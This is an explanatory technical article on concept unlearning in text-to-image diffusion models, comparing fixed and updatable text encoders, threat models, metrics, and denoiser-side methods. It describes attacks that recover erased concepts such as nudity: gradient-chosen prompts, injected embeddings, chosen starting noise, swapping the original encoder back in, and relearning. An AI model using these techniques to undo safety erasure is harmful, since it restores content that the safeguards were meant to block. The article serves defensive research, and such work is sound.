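# Threat models for concept unlearning in text-to-image diffusion models: fixed and updatable text encoders

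## How the model is built, what unlearning changes and what a threat model states

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written prompt. Most current systems, including the openly released Stable Diffusion and FLUX families, are diffusion models or close relatives, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. Because they were trained on very large collections of captioned images from the internet, they can produce nudity, the style of a living painter or the face of a real person. Concept unlearning, which many papers call concept erasure, changes a trained model so that it stops producing one chosen concept but still produces the rest.

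Filtering the training data and retraining from scratch takes much more compute than unlearning. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) reports that the filtered retraining behind Stable Diffusion 2.0 took 150,000 GPU-hours, while the paper's own unlearning method needs 1,000 small training steps. On the 4,703 prompts of I2P, a standard test set of prompts that tend to lead to inappropriate images, a nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and still flagged 417 from the retrained version 2.0.

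An unlearning method can change two main parts of the model: the network that processes the text and the network that makes the image. Researchers disagree about which to change. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who will try to recover the concept and with what access. Those assumptions make up a threat model, and stating one precisely requires some knowledge of how a prompt becomes an image.

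### From prompt to image

A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think* (Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a red cube", which becomes four tokens because the tokenizer splits "cube" in two. The text encoder then processes all the tokens together and outputs the text embedding, a list of vectors with one per token. Each vector also carries some information about the rest of the prompt.

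Text encoders have become much larger. Early versions of Stable Diffusion used a text encoder with about 124 million parameters, taken from CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Google's Imagen used T5, a language model with about 11 billion parameters. FLUX.2 uses large language models of the Mistral and Qwen families, and Qwen-Image uses a model that handles both text and images, according to the *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025). Some systems combine several encoders. Stable Diffusion 3, for example, has two CLIP encoders and a T5 encoder.

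The image begins as an array of random numbers, the starting noise. Stable Diffusion and many other models work on a compressed version of the image, called the latent. At each of $T$ steps, a network called the denoiser predicts the noise in the current latent $z_t$, and the sampler removes some of that noise to get $z_{t-1}$. A decoder then turns the final latent into pixels.

The text embedding enters the denoiser through a mechanism called cross-attention. Let $f$ stand for the image features at some layer and $e$ for the text embedding. The layer computes queries $Q = fW_Q$ from the image, and keys $K = eW_K$ and values $V = eW_V$ from the text, and combines them as

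$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,$$

where $d$ is the length of a key vector. Each location in the image thus gets a weight for every token and takes in a weighted mixture of the token values. The matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$ belong to the denoiser. This matters for sorting methods: one that edits only these two matrices acts on the very first thing that happens to the text embedding, yet it leaves the text encoder alone. Cross-attention is typical of the U-Net, the older type of denoiser. Many newer transformer denoisers put text and image tokens in one sequence and let them attend to one another, a design that *E-MMDiT* (2025) describes as joint attention.

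Training works by adding known noise and asking for it back. Take the latent $z_0$ of a training image with caption $p$, draw noise $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution, and form $z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$, where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as $t$ grows, so that later values of $t$ mean more noise. The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, minimises the denoising loss

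$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z_0,p,t,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, \tau(p), t)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

Here $\tau$ is the text encoder, so $\tau(p)$ is the caption's text embedding. For a share of the examples the trainers replace the caption with an empty one, written $\varnothing$, and the same network therefore also learns to predict noise without any text. At generation time the sampler uses both predictions and exaggerates the difference between them:

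$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t) + \alpha\left[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\tau(p),t) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing,t)\right], \qquad \alpha > 1.$$

The bracketed term is the direction in which the prompt shifts the image, and a larger $\alpha$ increases the shift. This method is called classifier-free guidance, and the best-known unlearning objective uses the same term.

For questions about unlearning, the whole pipeline reduces to two maps. Write $M = G \circ \tau$, or in full

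$$M(p,\xi) = G(\tau(p),\xi),$$

where $\xi$ is the starting noise together with any later randomness, $\tau$ stands for all the text encoders of the system taken together, and $G$ is everything after them: denoiser, sampler and decoder. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, make the same split. They define one map from prompt to image and another from embedding to image, and use the latter to test embeddings in a whole region around the concept.

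The split fits most current systems. In *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining*, Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call the design with a separately trained encoder "late fusion" and describe it as predominant. In "early fusion" models such as Chameleon and Emu3, however, a single network handles text and image tokens, so there is no $\tau$ to keep or change. Early fusion may become more common, because a 1.6-billion-parameter early-fusion model they trained from scratch beat a late-fusion diffusion system on image quality with 1/275 of the total pretraining compute.

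The image model $G$ probably shares the language work with the text encoder $\tau$. Spingarn and colleagues replaced each word's vectors with an average taken from unrelated sentences in which the word stood at the same position. This removed everything the encoder had computed about how the words of the prompt relate. Another AI model judged the images from three transformer-based models, Stable Diffusion 3 and two from the FLUX family, to be about as good and as faithful to the prompt as before. The researchers conclude that the image model itself works out much of the sentence structure. They used ordinary benchmark prompts, so the experiment does not show where the model represents any particular unwanted concept.

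### What unlearning changes

In this notation, a method that leaves the encoder fixed produces $G' \circ \tau$, and a method that updates only the encoder produces $G \circ \tau'$. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) also covers techniques that change no weights and intervene during image generation. These are convenient for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who has the model files can run the model without them, which was one of the original arguments for changing the weights.

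The reference method is Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, by Gandikota and colleagues. They start from a target distribution. If $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ is the probability that the original model with weights $\theta^*$ produces image $x$, and $P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)$ the probability that $x$ shows the concept $c$, the unlearned model should satisfy

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}.$$

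Images that clearly show the concept become less likely, and $\eta$ sets how strongly. To get from here to something trainable, take the gradient of the logarithm with respect to $x$. By Bayes' rule the gradient of $\log P(c \mid x)$ equals the gradient of $\log P(x \mid c)$ minus that of $\log P(x)$. A diffusion model's noise predictions stand in for exactly these gradients, up to a scaling factor. Substituting them gives the ESD objective:

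$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ESD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,e_c,t) - \Big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,e_c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,\varnothing,t)\right]\Big)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

Here $\theta$ are the weights in training, and $\theta^*$ are the weights of an untouched copy of the original model, which acts as the teacher. The embedding $e_c = \tau(c)$ encodes a short phrase that names the concept, and $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt. The latent $z_t$ is partly denoised, at step $t$, and is sampled from the model in training with the concept phrase as the prompt. The strength of the erasure is $\eta > 0$. The square bracket is the direction from guidance, with a minus sign in front. When the prompt names the concept, the new model therefore learns to move away from it, and $\eta$ sets how far. The method needs no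 images, only the phrase, and it has no term that protects other concepts.

Before anyone considered intervening in the text encoder, Gandikota and colleagues compared the effects of training different parts of the denoiser, a U-Net. Training the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) removed Van Gogh's style when the prompt contained his name and had little effect on other painters' styles. Training the remaining layers (ESD-u) removed aspects of his style everywhere, including from the work of other artists. The researchers recommend ESD-u for nudity, which should disappear even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

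The same objective can also train the text encoder, because the prediction for the concept depends on $\tau$ as well as on $G$. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the encoder with this loss in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. Newer encoder-side methods use other losses. The one in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) trains only the encoder's first block and transfers to FLUX without further training. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version of the ESD loss for newer flow-matching models, which predict a velocity (the direction and speed at which noise should turn into image) instead of the noise.

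### What a threat model states

A threat model states what the defender may change (the encoder, the denoiser, both, or only certain layers) and what the attacker may see and change. A claim that a concept is gone means little unless both are specified.

In the first ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that users could not get around the erasure even with access to the weights, and that the weights were therefore safe to distribute. They did not specify what a user might do with that access. A year later, Zhang and colleagues tested ESD against an attacker who left the weights unchanged and used the model's gradients to choose prompts, and nudity came back in 73.24% of attempts.

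The literature contains six kinds of attacker access that are worth keeping apart:

- With prompts only, the attacker types text and sees at most the images that come back (the black-box case).
- With prompts and gradients, the attacker still enters nothing but text, but uses the model's weights and gradients to choose it (the white-box case).
- With their own embeddings, attackers supply vectors that need not match any words.
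- With their own starting noise, attackers set $\xi$ themselves and can leave the prompt empty.
- With their own choice of components, attackers assemble the pipeline and may pair an unlearned part with an unmodified one.
- With further training, attackers continue to train the released weights until the concept returns, which is known as relearning.

These cannot be ranked in a single order, because an attacker may be allowed to see part of a system without being allowed to change it. *Selective Fine-Tuning for Targeted and Robust Concept Unlearning* (Mansi, Kori and colleagues, 2026) gives one of the more careful definitions. Its static attacker knows nothing about the deployed model and prepares prompts in advance, often with a substitute model. Its adaptive attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the unlearning procedure, but acts only through prompts. The paper treats recovery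 by further training as a separate test. *DSS* (Gong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker differently. This attacker may know the defence algorithm, including its thresholds, may query the system repeatedly and may optimise embeddings as well as text, but cannot change any part of the running pipeline. An attack ruled out by one of these definitions may be allowed by the other.

An attacker can insert an embedding in two places. One is the input of the text encoder, where the attacker adds a new token vector and $\tau$ still processes it along with the rest of the prompt. The other is $G$ itself, which can be given a finished text embedding directly, bypassing $\tau$. Papers use "embedding attack" for both. These attacks do not always require access to the unlearned weights. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests text prompts, learned embeddings and latents recovered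 from images, includes a setting in which the attacker learns the embedding on the ordinary public model and then uses it on the unlearned one. The test in *TINA* (2026) acts on the starting noise and leaves the text empty.

Some assumptions appear outside a paper's threat model section. Mansi, Kori and colleagues assume in their method section, after the threat model, that the text encoder is optimally trained and robust to perturbations, "as in all previous works in this domain". Not all previous work made this assumption, since their own comparison includes the encoder-side method of Zhang and colleagues. It is also a strong assumption for a defence against adversarial prompts, because these prompts reach the denoiser only through the encoder.

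### Three meanings of "frozen"

Many papers describe the text encoder as frozen, and the word covers three different facts.

Calling a text encoder "frozen" can mean three things. It can mean that the model's builders did not train the encoder along with the denoiser. *PixelDiT* (2025), which introduces an image generator, uses the word this way for its "frozen Gemma-2 encoder", a ready-made language model. It can also mean that the defender chose an unlearning method that does not change the encoder. *The Linear Geometry of Interpretable Tokens* (2025) describes methods that tune the U-Net "while freezing other components". Finally, it can mean that the attacker cannot change the encoder, as in the fixed pipeline of Gong and colleagues.

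Whether a text encoder was trained with the rest of the model, whether unlearning changes it and whether an attacker can change it are separate questions. The builders of Stable Diffusion 1.4 used CLIP's text encoder without training it further. Years later, Zhang and colleagues updated that encoder to remove nudity, using a method named AdvUnlearn. A gradient-based prompt attack recovered nudity in 21.13% of attempts with their encoder, compared with 100% with the original encoder and the same denoiser. Anyone who has downloaded the model can put the original encoder back. If a company runs the updated version on its own servers and accepts only prompts, outsiders cannot change the encoder, although the defender has. ESD, applied to the same base model, leaves the encoder as it was, but anyone with the files can still replace it. The builders of GLIDE, an early text-to-image system, trained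 the part that processes prompts with the rest of the model, on pairs of images and captions. A defender could still leave that part unchanged, and a company could still prevent users from changing it.

This confusion affects what researchers test. *Model Integrity when Unlearning with T2I Diffusion Models* (Schioppa, Hoogeboom and Heek, 2024) assumes a "fixed, non-updatable text-encoder", partly because some developers compute the text embeddings of the training captions once and store them. It then says that because the encoder cannot be modified, its setting rules out the adversarial attacks that others use to train more robust models. This does not seem to follow, because those attacks change the encoder's input and leave its weights as they are. To exclude them, the threat model would have to restrict the attacker's inputs, but a fixed encoder restricts only what the defender can change.

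### How researchers score the result

The usual measure of removal is the attack success rate. Given a set $\mathcal{A}$ of attack prompts, the unlearned model $M'$ and a detector $D$ that returns 1 if an image shows the concept and 0 if not,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{p \in \mathcal{A}} D(M'(p)).$$

A lower value is better for the defender. The detector for nudity is often NudeNet, an image classifier for exposed body parts. Kim and Qi's "erasure success rate" also counts the images in which the concept still appears, so a low value means successful erasure, despite the name.

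An ASR means little without the set of attacks used to measure it. In the comparison by Mansi, Kori and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5 without any unlearning scores 17.9% on the plain I2P prompts and 98.9% under P4D, an attack that uses gradients. ESD scores 14.0% and 75.0%. The 14.0% alone could be misleading as a sign that the concept is nearly gone, because the model without unlearning scores only 3.9 percentage points higher on the same prompts.

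ASR also depends on how many queries the attacker can make. Mansi, Marzari and Leofante attacked three unlearned versions of SD-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. At 100 queries, the ASR was 0% for all three. At 10,000, it was 8% for ESD, 60% for TraSCE, which steers generation without training, and 65% for UCE, which edits cross-attention weights by formula, and the rates were still rising. A low ASR therefore means that a particular search failed within a particular budget, and it is only a lower bound on the success rate of an attacker who makes more queries.

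For everything the model is supposed to keep, most papers report two numbers. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, compares a large set of generated images with a set of real ones. A standard image network turns every image into a feature vector, and the score is the distance between the two clouds of vectors, each summarised by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right),$$

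with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated. Lower is better. The CLIP score measures whether images match their prompts: CLIP embeds both, and the score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, averaged over many pairs. Higher is better. Some authors multiply it by 100, which is why Stable Diffusion appears with 0.311 in one table and 31.3 in another.

Removing a concept conflicts with retaining the model's other abilities, and experiments with the ESD loss show how much. Zhang and colleagues applied the loss separately to the denoiser and the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, then ran the same gradient-based prompt attack on both resulting models.

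| Model | Part trained | ASR | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | none | 100% | 16.70 |
| ESD | denoiser (U-Net) | 73.24% | 18.18 |
| ESD | text encoder | 3.52% | 59.10 |

Unlearning in the encoder does much better on ASR alone, but an FID of 59 means that the model has become much worse at ordinary images, and one can always lower the ASR by breaking the generator. Denoiser-side methods can also reduce image quality. SalUn, which tunes a selected subset of the denoiser's weights, holds P4D's ASR to 1.3% in the comparison by Mansi, Kori and colleagues, but its FID is 27 points above that of the original model. Comparisons between encoder-side and denoiser-side methods are only informative when the methods retain similar image quality.

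An unlearned model can have good FID and CLIP scores and still be damaged close to the erased concept. Schioppa and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with several methods and then asked for paintings in the style of Vermeer. Two existing methods had also lost much of Vermeer's style, although their FID stayed within 0.5 and their CLIP score within 0.2 of the other models' scores. Both scores are computed over tens of thousands of everyday captions, so the loss of one painter barely changes them. Schioppa and colleagues propose an integrity metric that compares the original and unlearned models image by image. Each model generates a picture from the same prompt and random seed, and the metric averages the perceptual difference over prompts that unlearning should not affect. The result depends on the choice of prompts, so a tester has to think of including Vermeer to find damage to his style.

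## The case for keeping the text encoder fixed

Keeping the text encoder fixed rules out one place where a defender could remove a concept. Schioppa and colleagues at Google DeepMind accept this restriction because of how developers build large image models. In their setting, the encoder is a ready-made large language model and the developer has already run every training caption through it, so unlearning has to work on the denoiser. Other methods, including UCE and TRuST, also change only the denoiser.

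Their own model fits this description. They trained a denoiser with 2 billion parameters from scratch and paired it with the encoder half of T5-XXL, the only part that image models use. The full T5-XXL has about 11 billion parameters. They count the encoder as 4 billion, twice the size of the denoiser. Training ran for a million steps with 2,048 images per step, at 128×128 pixels and without a compressed latent. Before training, they computed the text embeddings for the whole training set.

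The paper gives its reasons for the restriction in only a few sentences. Other developers' technical reports contain figures for most of them, and some of the reasons are stronger than others.

### Stored embeddings and the cost of replacing them

A frozen encoder always returns the same vectors for the same caption, so a developer can run it once per caption, save the output and leave the encoder out of training. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024), the Stable Diffusion 3 paper, reports that the model's T5 encoder occupies 19.05 GB of GPU memory and takes 17.46 milliseconds per caption. Running T5 inside the training loop of a 2-billion-parameter denoiser would make each step 98.3% longer, compared with 2.6% for the smaller of the model's two CLIP encoders and 15.6% for the larger. Precomputing avoids this extra time, but each caption's T5 embedding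 takes up 630.7 kB on disk, nearly ten times as much as the compressed image it belongs to.

If an unlearning method changes the encoder, the saved vectors no longer match what the encoder would now produce. An illustrative estimate gives the size of the archive that the developer would have to replace. Suppose that each caption has 128 tokens, each token gets 4,096 numbers and each number takes 2 bytes:

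$$128 \times 4096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.05 \text{ MB per caption}.$$

At the assumed sizes, the encodings of a billion captions take up about a petabyte. These sizes are realistic, since the three encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 together produce 0.95 MB per caption. Computing the encodings at T5's 17.46 milliseconds per caption would take roughly 4,850 GPU-hours, about 3% of the 150,000 GPU-hours that the filtered retraining of Stable Diffusion 2.0 took, although the hardware may differ. A large company could manage this once. It would be more of a burden for a developer who receives requests every few weeks to remove artists or private individuals, unless the developer handles many requests at a time.

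Stale embeddings only matter if someone trains the denoiser again, but developers often do. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes 700,000 steps of pre-training, 250,000 steps of continued training at higher resolutions and about 10,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning and distillation into a faster version. A developer with stored embeddings who updates the encoder partway through such a sequence can either encode all the captions again or keep training the denoiser on the old embeddings. Using the old embeddings may do little harm, because a good encoder-side method should barely move the embeddings of unrelated captions, but Schioppa and colleagues do not measure this.

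Some developers keep no archive of text embeddings that could go stale. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), a report on a family of image and video generators, says the embeddings were computed during training because each is about 50 times as large as the latent of a low-resolution image, and storing them all would have strained the connection to storage. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* describes an intermediate approach, in which one group of machines filters and encodes the image-caption pairs and caches the results, while a second group fetches them and only trains the denoiser.

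Longer captions make storage less attractive. In the final training stage of *MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026), a caption can have up to 4,096 tokens with 4,096 numbers each. At two bytes per number, one such caption would take up about 34 MB, 32 times the estimate above. So the staleness argument is good for a set-up like that of Schioppa and colleagues, but it may apply to fewer developers as prompts get longer.

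### Large encoders and shared encoders

The second reason is the encoder's size. Most developers now use an existing language model as the encoder, and several state that they did not train it. Stability AI says on Replicate's *Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large* page that its model uses "three fixed, pretrained text encoders". The reports on Qwen-Image, Qwen-Image-2.0 and MOSS-Image describe their encoders as frozen. Black Forest Labs' announcement, *FLUX.2* (2025), identifies the encoder as a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model but does not mention whether the company trained it further.

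The table compares the sizes of the text encoders and the denoisers they are used with. The denoiser sizes for Stable Diffusion 3.5 come from ComfyUI Wiki's *Stable Diffusion 3.5* page. The encoder total is estimated from the memory the same three encoders use in Stable Diffusion 3, assuming four bytes per parameter. *SeFi-Image* (2026) describes a family of smaller generators.

| Model | Text encoder | Encoder parameters | Denoiser parameters |
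|---|---|---|---|
| Model of Schioppa and colleagues | T5-XXL | 4 billion | 2 billion |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | two CLIP encoders, T5-XXL | about 5.6 billion | 2.5 billion |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | two CLIP encoders, T5-XXL | about 5.6 billion | 8 billion |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 20 billion |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | Mistral Small 3.2 | 24 billion | 32 billion |
| SeFi-Image 1B | Qwen3-VL-2B | 2 billion | 1.2 billion |
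| MOSS-Image | Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 5 billion |

The text encoder is larger than the denoiser in four of these seven models. It is smaller in the three with the largest denoisers, so the argument from size is weakest for the biggest systems. Parameter counts can also be misleading. For example, *Lens* (2026) takes its text features from GPT-OSS, a language model that has 20 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for any one token.

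Encoder size matters for unlearning mainly because of memory. Training with the usual optimisers, Adam and its variants, requires storing four numbers per parameter, namely the weight, its gradient and two running averages. At full precision this takes 16 bytes per parameter, or about 64 GB for the encoder of Schioppa and colleagues and 384 GB for that of FLUX.2 [dev]. An encoder-side method that uses the ESD loss also needs the denoiser in memory, because the loss compares noise predictions and its gradient must pass back through the denoiser to reach the encoder. A denoiser-side method that uses stored embeddings does not need to load the encoder.

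However, an encoder-side method doesn't have to train the whole encoder. At least one trains only the first block, which removes most of the gradients and running averages from this sum. Encoder-side unlearning is therefore still possible with a large encoder, though it takes more resources.

When the text encoder is a large language model, changing it also puts more abilities at risk. *SeFi-Image* lists long prompts, counting, spatial relations and the rendering of text, in both Chinese and English, among the reasons for choosing such an encoder. According to *Lens*, a strong language model lets an image generator accept prompts in other languages after training on English captions only. An unlearning method that changes the encoder has to preserve all these abilities, and a test on everyday English captions would not show whether the model had become worse at following prompts in Thai.

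Some evidence suggests that encoders are easy to damage. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the plain ESD loss harmed image quality far more when applied to the text encoder than when applied to the denoiser. But that loss doesn't protect other concepts, and the encoder was a small CLIP model, so the result is weak evidence of how a careful method would affect a language model with billions of parameters.

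The third reason is that the encoder may be used for other tasks. In FLUX.2 [dev], the Mistral model that encodes prompts can also rewrite them into more detailed ones before generation, according to DeepInfra's copy of the developer's instructions. A company might also use the same model for a chatbot. Changing it to remove an artist's style from images could then change how it writes about that artist. Keeping a separate copy for images would avoid this, but at two bytes for each of its 24 billion parameters, the copy would need another 48 GB of memory wherever the system runs.

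Many systems don't share the encoder in this way. *Lens* rewrites prompts with a separate model, which users can replace without retraining the generator. Qwen-Image-2.0 rewrites prompts with a specially trained version of Qwen3.5-9B and encodes them with Qwen3-VL. Sharing, like size, makes an updated encoder more burdensome, but developers can work around both.

MOSS-Image passes the frozen language model's output through a linear projection and two text-only transformer blocks before it reaches the main denoiser. A defender could change these layers without altering the language model, any stored embeddings or any other product that uses the encoder. This could give the defender some of the benefits of both a fixed and an updatable encoder.

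### Which part a user can replace

The arguments so far concern the burden on the developer. Another argument, which Schioppa and colleagues do not make, concerns what happens after the developer releases a model's weights, and it seems at least as strong.

A user can undo unlearning in the text encoder by swapping the original back in, since anyone can download T5, CLIP, Qwen or Mistral from the organisation that trained it. Undoing unlearning in the denoiser the same way requires an unmodified denoiser. The original denoiser for Stable Diffusion 1.4 is public, but a developer who carries out unlearning before releasing a new model can keep the unmodified denoiser private.

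Current software makes the encoder especially easy to leave out. FLUX.2 [dev] is too large for most home computers, so its model card, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2-dev*, includes sample code that loads the system without a text encoder, sends the prompt to a remote server and receives the text embedding. Hugging Face's *Flux2* documentation, for the widely used Diffusers library, lists precomputed embeddings among the ordinary inputs, as an easy way to adjust the weight of parts of a prompt. A user who follows the sample code never runs a local encoder, so unlearning in the encoder would affect this user only if the server's operator installed the updated version.

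Black Forest Labs tried to suppress some concepts before the release. Its model card describes several rounds of fine-tuning against synthetic child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, and a final external evaluation with about 2,800 prompts. It does not specify whether the fine-tuning changed the transformer, the encoder or both, which is important for a release with open weights.

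A change to the denoiser is harder to undo by exchanging files than a change to the text encoder, provided that the original denoiser is not public. This does not show that a denoiser-side method removes the concept from the denoiser.

### Preserving everything else

Whoever restricts unlearning to the denoiser has to change the network that draws every image, and Schioppa and colleagues devote most of their paper to limiting the damage. Written out for an original model $M$, an unlearned model $M'$ and a set $\mathcal{P}_r$ of unrelated prompts, their integrity metric is

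$$I = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}_r,\,\xi}\left[\mathrm{LPIPS}\big(M(p,\xi),\, M'(p,\xi)\big)\right].$$

LPIPS measures how different two images look. It passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the resulting features, which makes it less sensitive than a pixel-by-pixel comparison to differences that people would hardly notice. Here it runs from 0 to 1, and $I = 0$ means the two models produce identical images.

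Training directly on $I$ would be slow, because every update would require generating complete images and passing gradients through all the sampling steps and through the LPIPS network. The researchers replace it with something cheaper, in two steps. Images with similar pixels also have a small LPIPS distance. And if two denoisers make similar noise predictions, they end up with similar pixels when they start from the same noise. It is therefore enough to keep the noise predictions close:

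$$\mathcal{L}_I(\theta) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tau(p),t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,\tau(p),t)\right\|_2^2\right].$$

As before, $\theta^*$ are the weights of the original model. The noisy image $x_t$ replaces the latent $z_t$ because this model works on pixels. The weight of the term, $\beta$, is 10 in all the experiments. The embedding $\tau(p)$ can be read directly from storage.

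The integrity loss trains the new model to match the old model's predictions, including its mistakes. The ordinary denoising loss instead compares the new model's prediction with the noise added to a training image, so the model may start producing different images as long as they fit the data. The difference matters most for people who lack the original training data and have to generate substitute images with the model itself. In that situation, the integrity loss gave a lower FID than the denoising loss, by 3.8 points when the concept was a celebrity, 1.4 for an artist and 3.9 for an animal.

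The paper combines $\mathcal{L}_I$ with two ways of removing a concept. The simpler method, Saddle, reverses the usual training objective on a forget set $\mathcal{D}_f$ of images and captions that show the concept:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Saddle}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,p)\sim\mathcal{D}_f,\,t,\,\epsilon}\left[\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,\tau(p),t)\right\|_2^2\right] + \mathcal{L}_I(\theta).$$

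The minus sign makes the denoiser worse at predicting noise for the concept, and the second term limits changes to its predictions elsewhere. Saddle gives no control over what replaces the concept. A prompt for a Van Gogh painting produced a sketch, and a prompt for a cat produced a "blob of fur".

OVW, short for "overwrite", lets the defender choose the replacement. The defender keeps the captions in the forget set but exchanges their images for a target, which in the experiments was a plain grey background. Write $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_f$ for this altered set and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{den}}$ for the ordinary denoising loss. OVW alternates between a training step on each of two losses:

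$$\mathcal{L}^{1} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{den}}(\theta;\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_f) + \mathcal{L}_I(\theta), \qquad \mathcal{L}^{2} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{den}}(\theta;\tilde{\mathcal{D}}_f) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{help}}(\theta).$$

The help loss has the same form as $\mathcal{L}_I$ but uses prompts close to the erased concept, where damage is most likely. To find them, the researchers had a language model write 1,024 candidates, such as prompts for other painters or other animals, and kept the 256 that a sentence-similarity model placed nearest to the forget prompts. They held out Vermeer and frogs for testing. Without the help loss, erasing Van Gogh also affected Vermeer. The painting kept its content but came out in shades of grey, presumably because of the grey target.

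Neither the metric nor the integrity loss depends on a fixed encoder. One could compare images from a model with an updated encoder in the same way, and Schioppa and colleagues note that Zhang and colleagues use a similar loss term. Better preservation is therefore an argument for using this kind of loss, and only indirectly for applying it to the denoiser.

### Results for a celebrity, Van Gogh and cats

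The researchers separately removed three concepts: a celebrity's face, Van Gogh's style and the whole category of cats. For each, they took 128 prompts that reliably produced the concept in the original model and used an image classifier to estimate how often the concept still appeared after removal. Each cell in the table lists this rate, the integrity metric $I$ and FID, in that order. Lower is better for all three, and the original model has an FID of 9.21. The earlier methods EraseDiff and Selective Amnesia include a term to protect other concepts, unlike ESD and SalUn as tested here.

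| Method | Celebrity | Van Gogh | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.78% / 0.21 / 12.1 | 0.90% / 0.33 / 14.2 | 47.57% / 0.45 / 23.1 |
| SalUn | 2.34% / 0.22 / 11.2 | 0.89% / 0.32 / 13.2 | 47.27% / 0.45 / 24.0 |
| EraseDiff | 3.90% / 0.22 / 8.7 | <0.01% / 0.21 / 9.0 | 88.24% / 0.26 / 8.3 |
| Selective Amnesia | 5.47% / 0.16 / 10.8 | <0.01% / 0.20 / 9.7 | 0.25% / 0.33 / 20.8 |
| Saddle | 2.34% / 0.14 / 9.3 | 2.47% / 0.09 / 9.4 | 0.64% / 0.13 / 11.3 |
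| OVW | 10.9% / 0.08 / 9.1 | <0.01% / 0.08 / 9.0 | 9.1% / 0.12 / 11.3 |

OVW's clearest success is with Van Gogh's style. It removes the style as completely as any other method and changes unrelated images much less, with an $I$ of 0.08 against 0.20 for the best earlier method. Saddle preserves unrelated images almost as well, but it leaves more of Van Gogh's style than any other method in the comparison (2.47%).

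For the celebrity, OVW preserves the most and removes the least. The face still appears in 10.9% of cases, which would hardly satisfy someone who had asked for their likeness to be removed. ESD does best at 0.78%. With only 128 prompts, 0.78% corresponds to a single image and 10.9% to 14. Saddle's lead over Selective Amnesia on $I$, 0.14 against 0.16, is no larger than the variation the researchers estimated from three runs.

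Cats are much harder to remove, probably because so many training images contain them. After ESD or SalUn, the model still produces a cat almost half the time, and after EraseDiff it does so in 88% of cases. Selective Amnesia removes cats almost entirely but more than doubles FID. Saddle is the only method that brings the rate below 1% without severe damage. Both new methods, OVW and Saddle, still raise FID by about 2 points on this task, and the paper's rule of thumb is that a difference of more than 1 is noticeable. OVW leaves cats in 9.1% of cases after 20,000 training steps, while Saddle needs 1,100 steps.

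A denoiser-side method can remove a style or a broad category and leave most other images nearly unchanged, at least for plain requests. Its advantage over ESD and SalUn comes partly from a term that protects other concepts. All the results come from one model, which produces small images, and from one concept of each kind. In early experiments, updating only the cross-attention layers gave either a worse FID or less complete removal than updating the whole network, so the method has to change a lot of the denoiser to work.

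The classifier can also fail to detect traces of an erased concept. EraseDiff scored below 0.01% for Van Gogh, but the researchers could still recognize features of the original painting in its images. They call for better ways to judge what an unlearned model produces for the forgotten prompts.

The paper tests no adversarial attacks. All 128 prompts per concept are ordinary prompts that worked on the original model. The researchers explicitly exclude learned embeddings and adversarial training, partly because they believe that assuming a fixed encoder rules out certain attacks. The rates in the table therefore apply to a user who asks for the concept openly and does not rephrase the request. ESD scored 0.90% on Van Gogh in this setting, but did far worse when Zhang and colleagues used gradients to choose the prompts, on a different model and with nudity as the concept.

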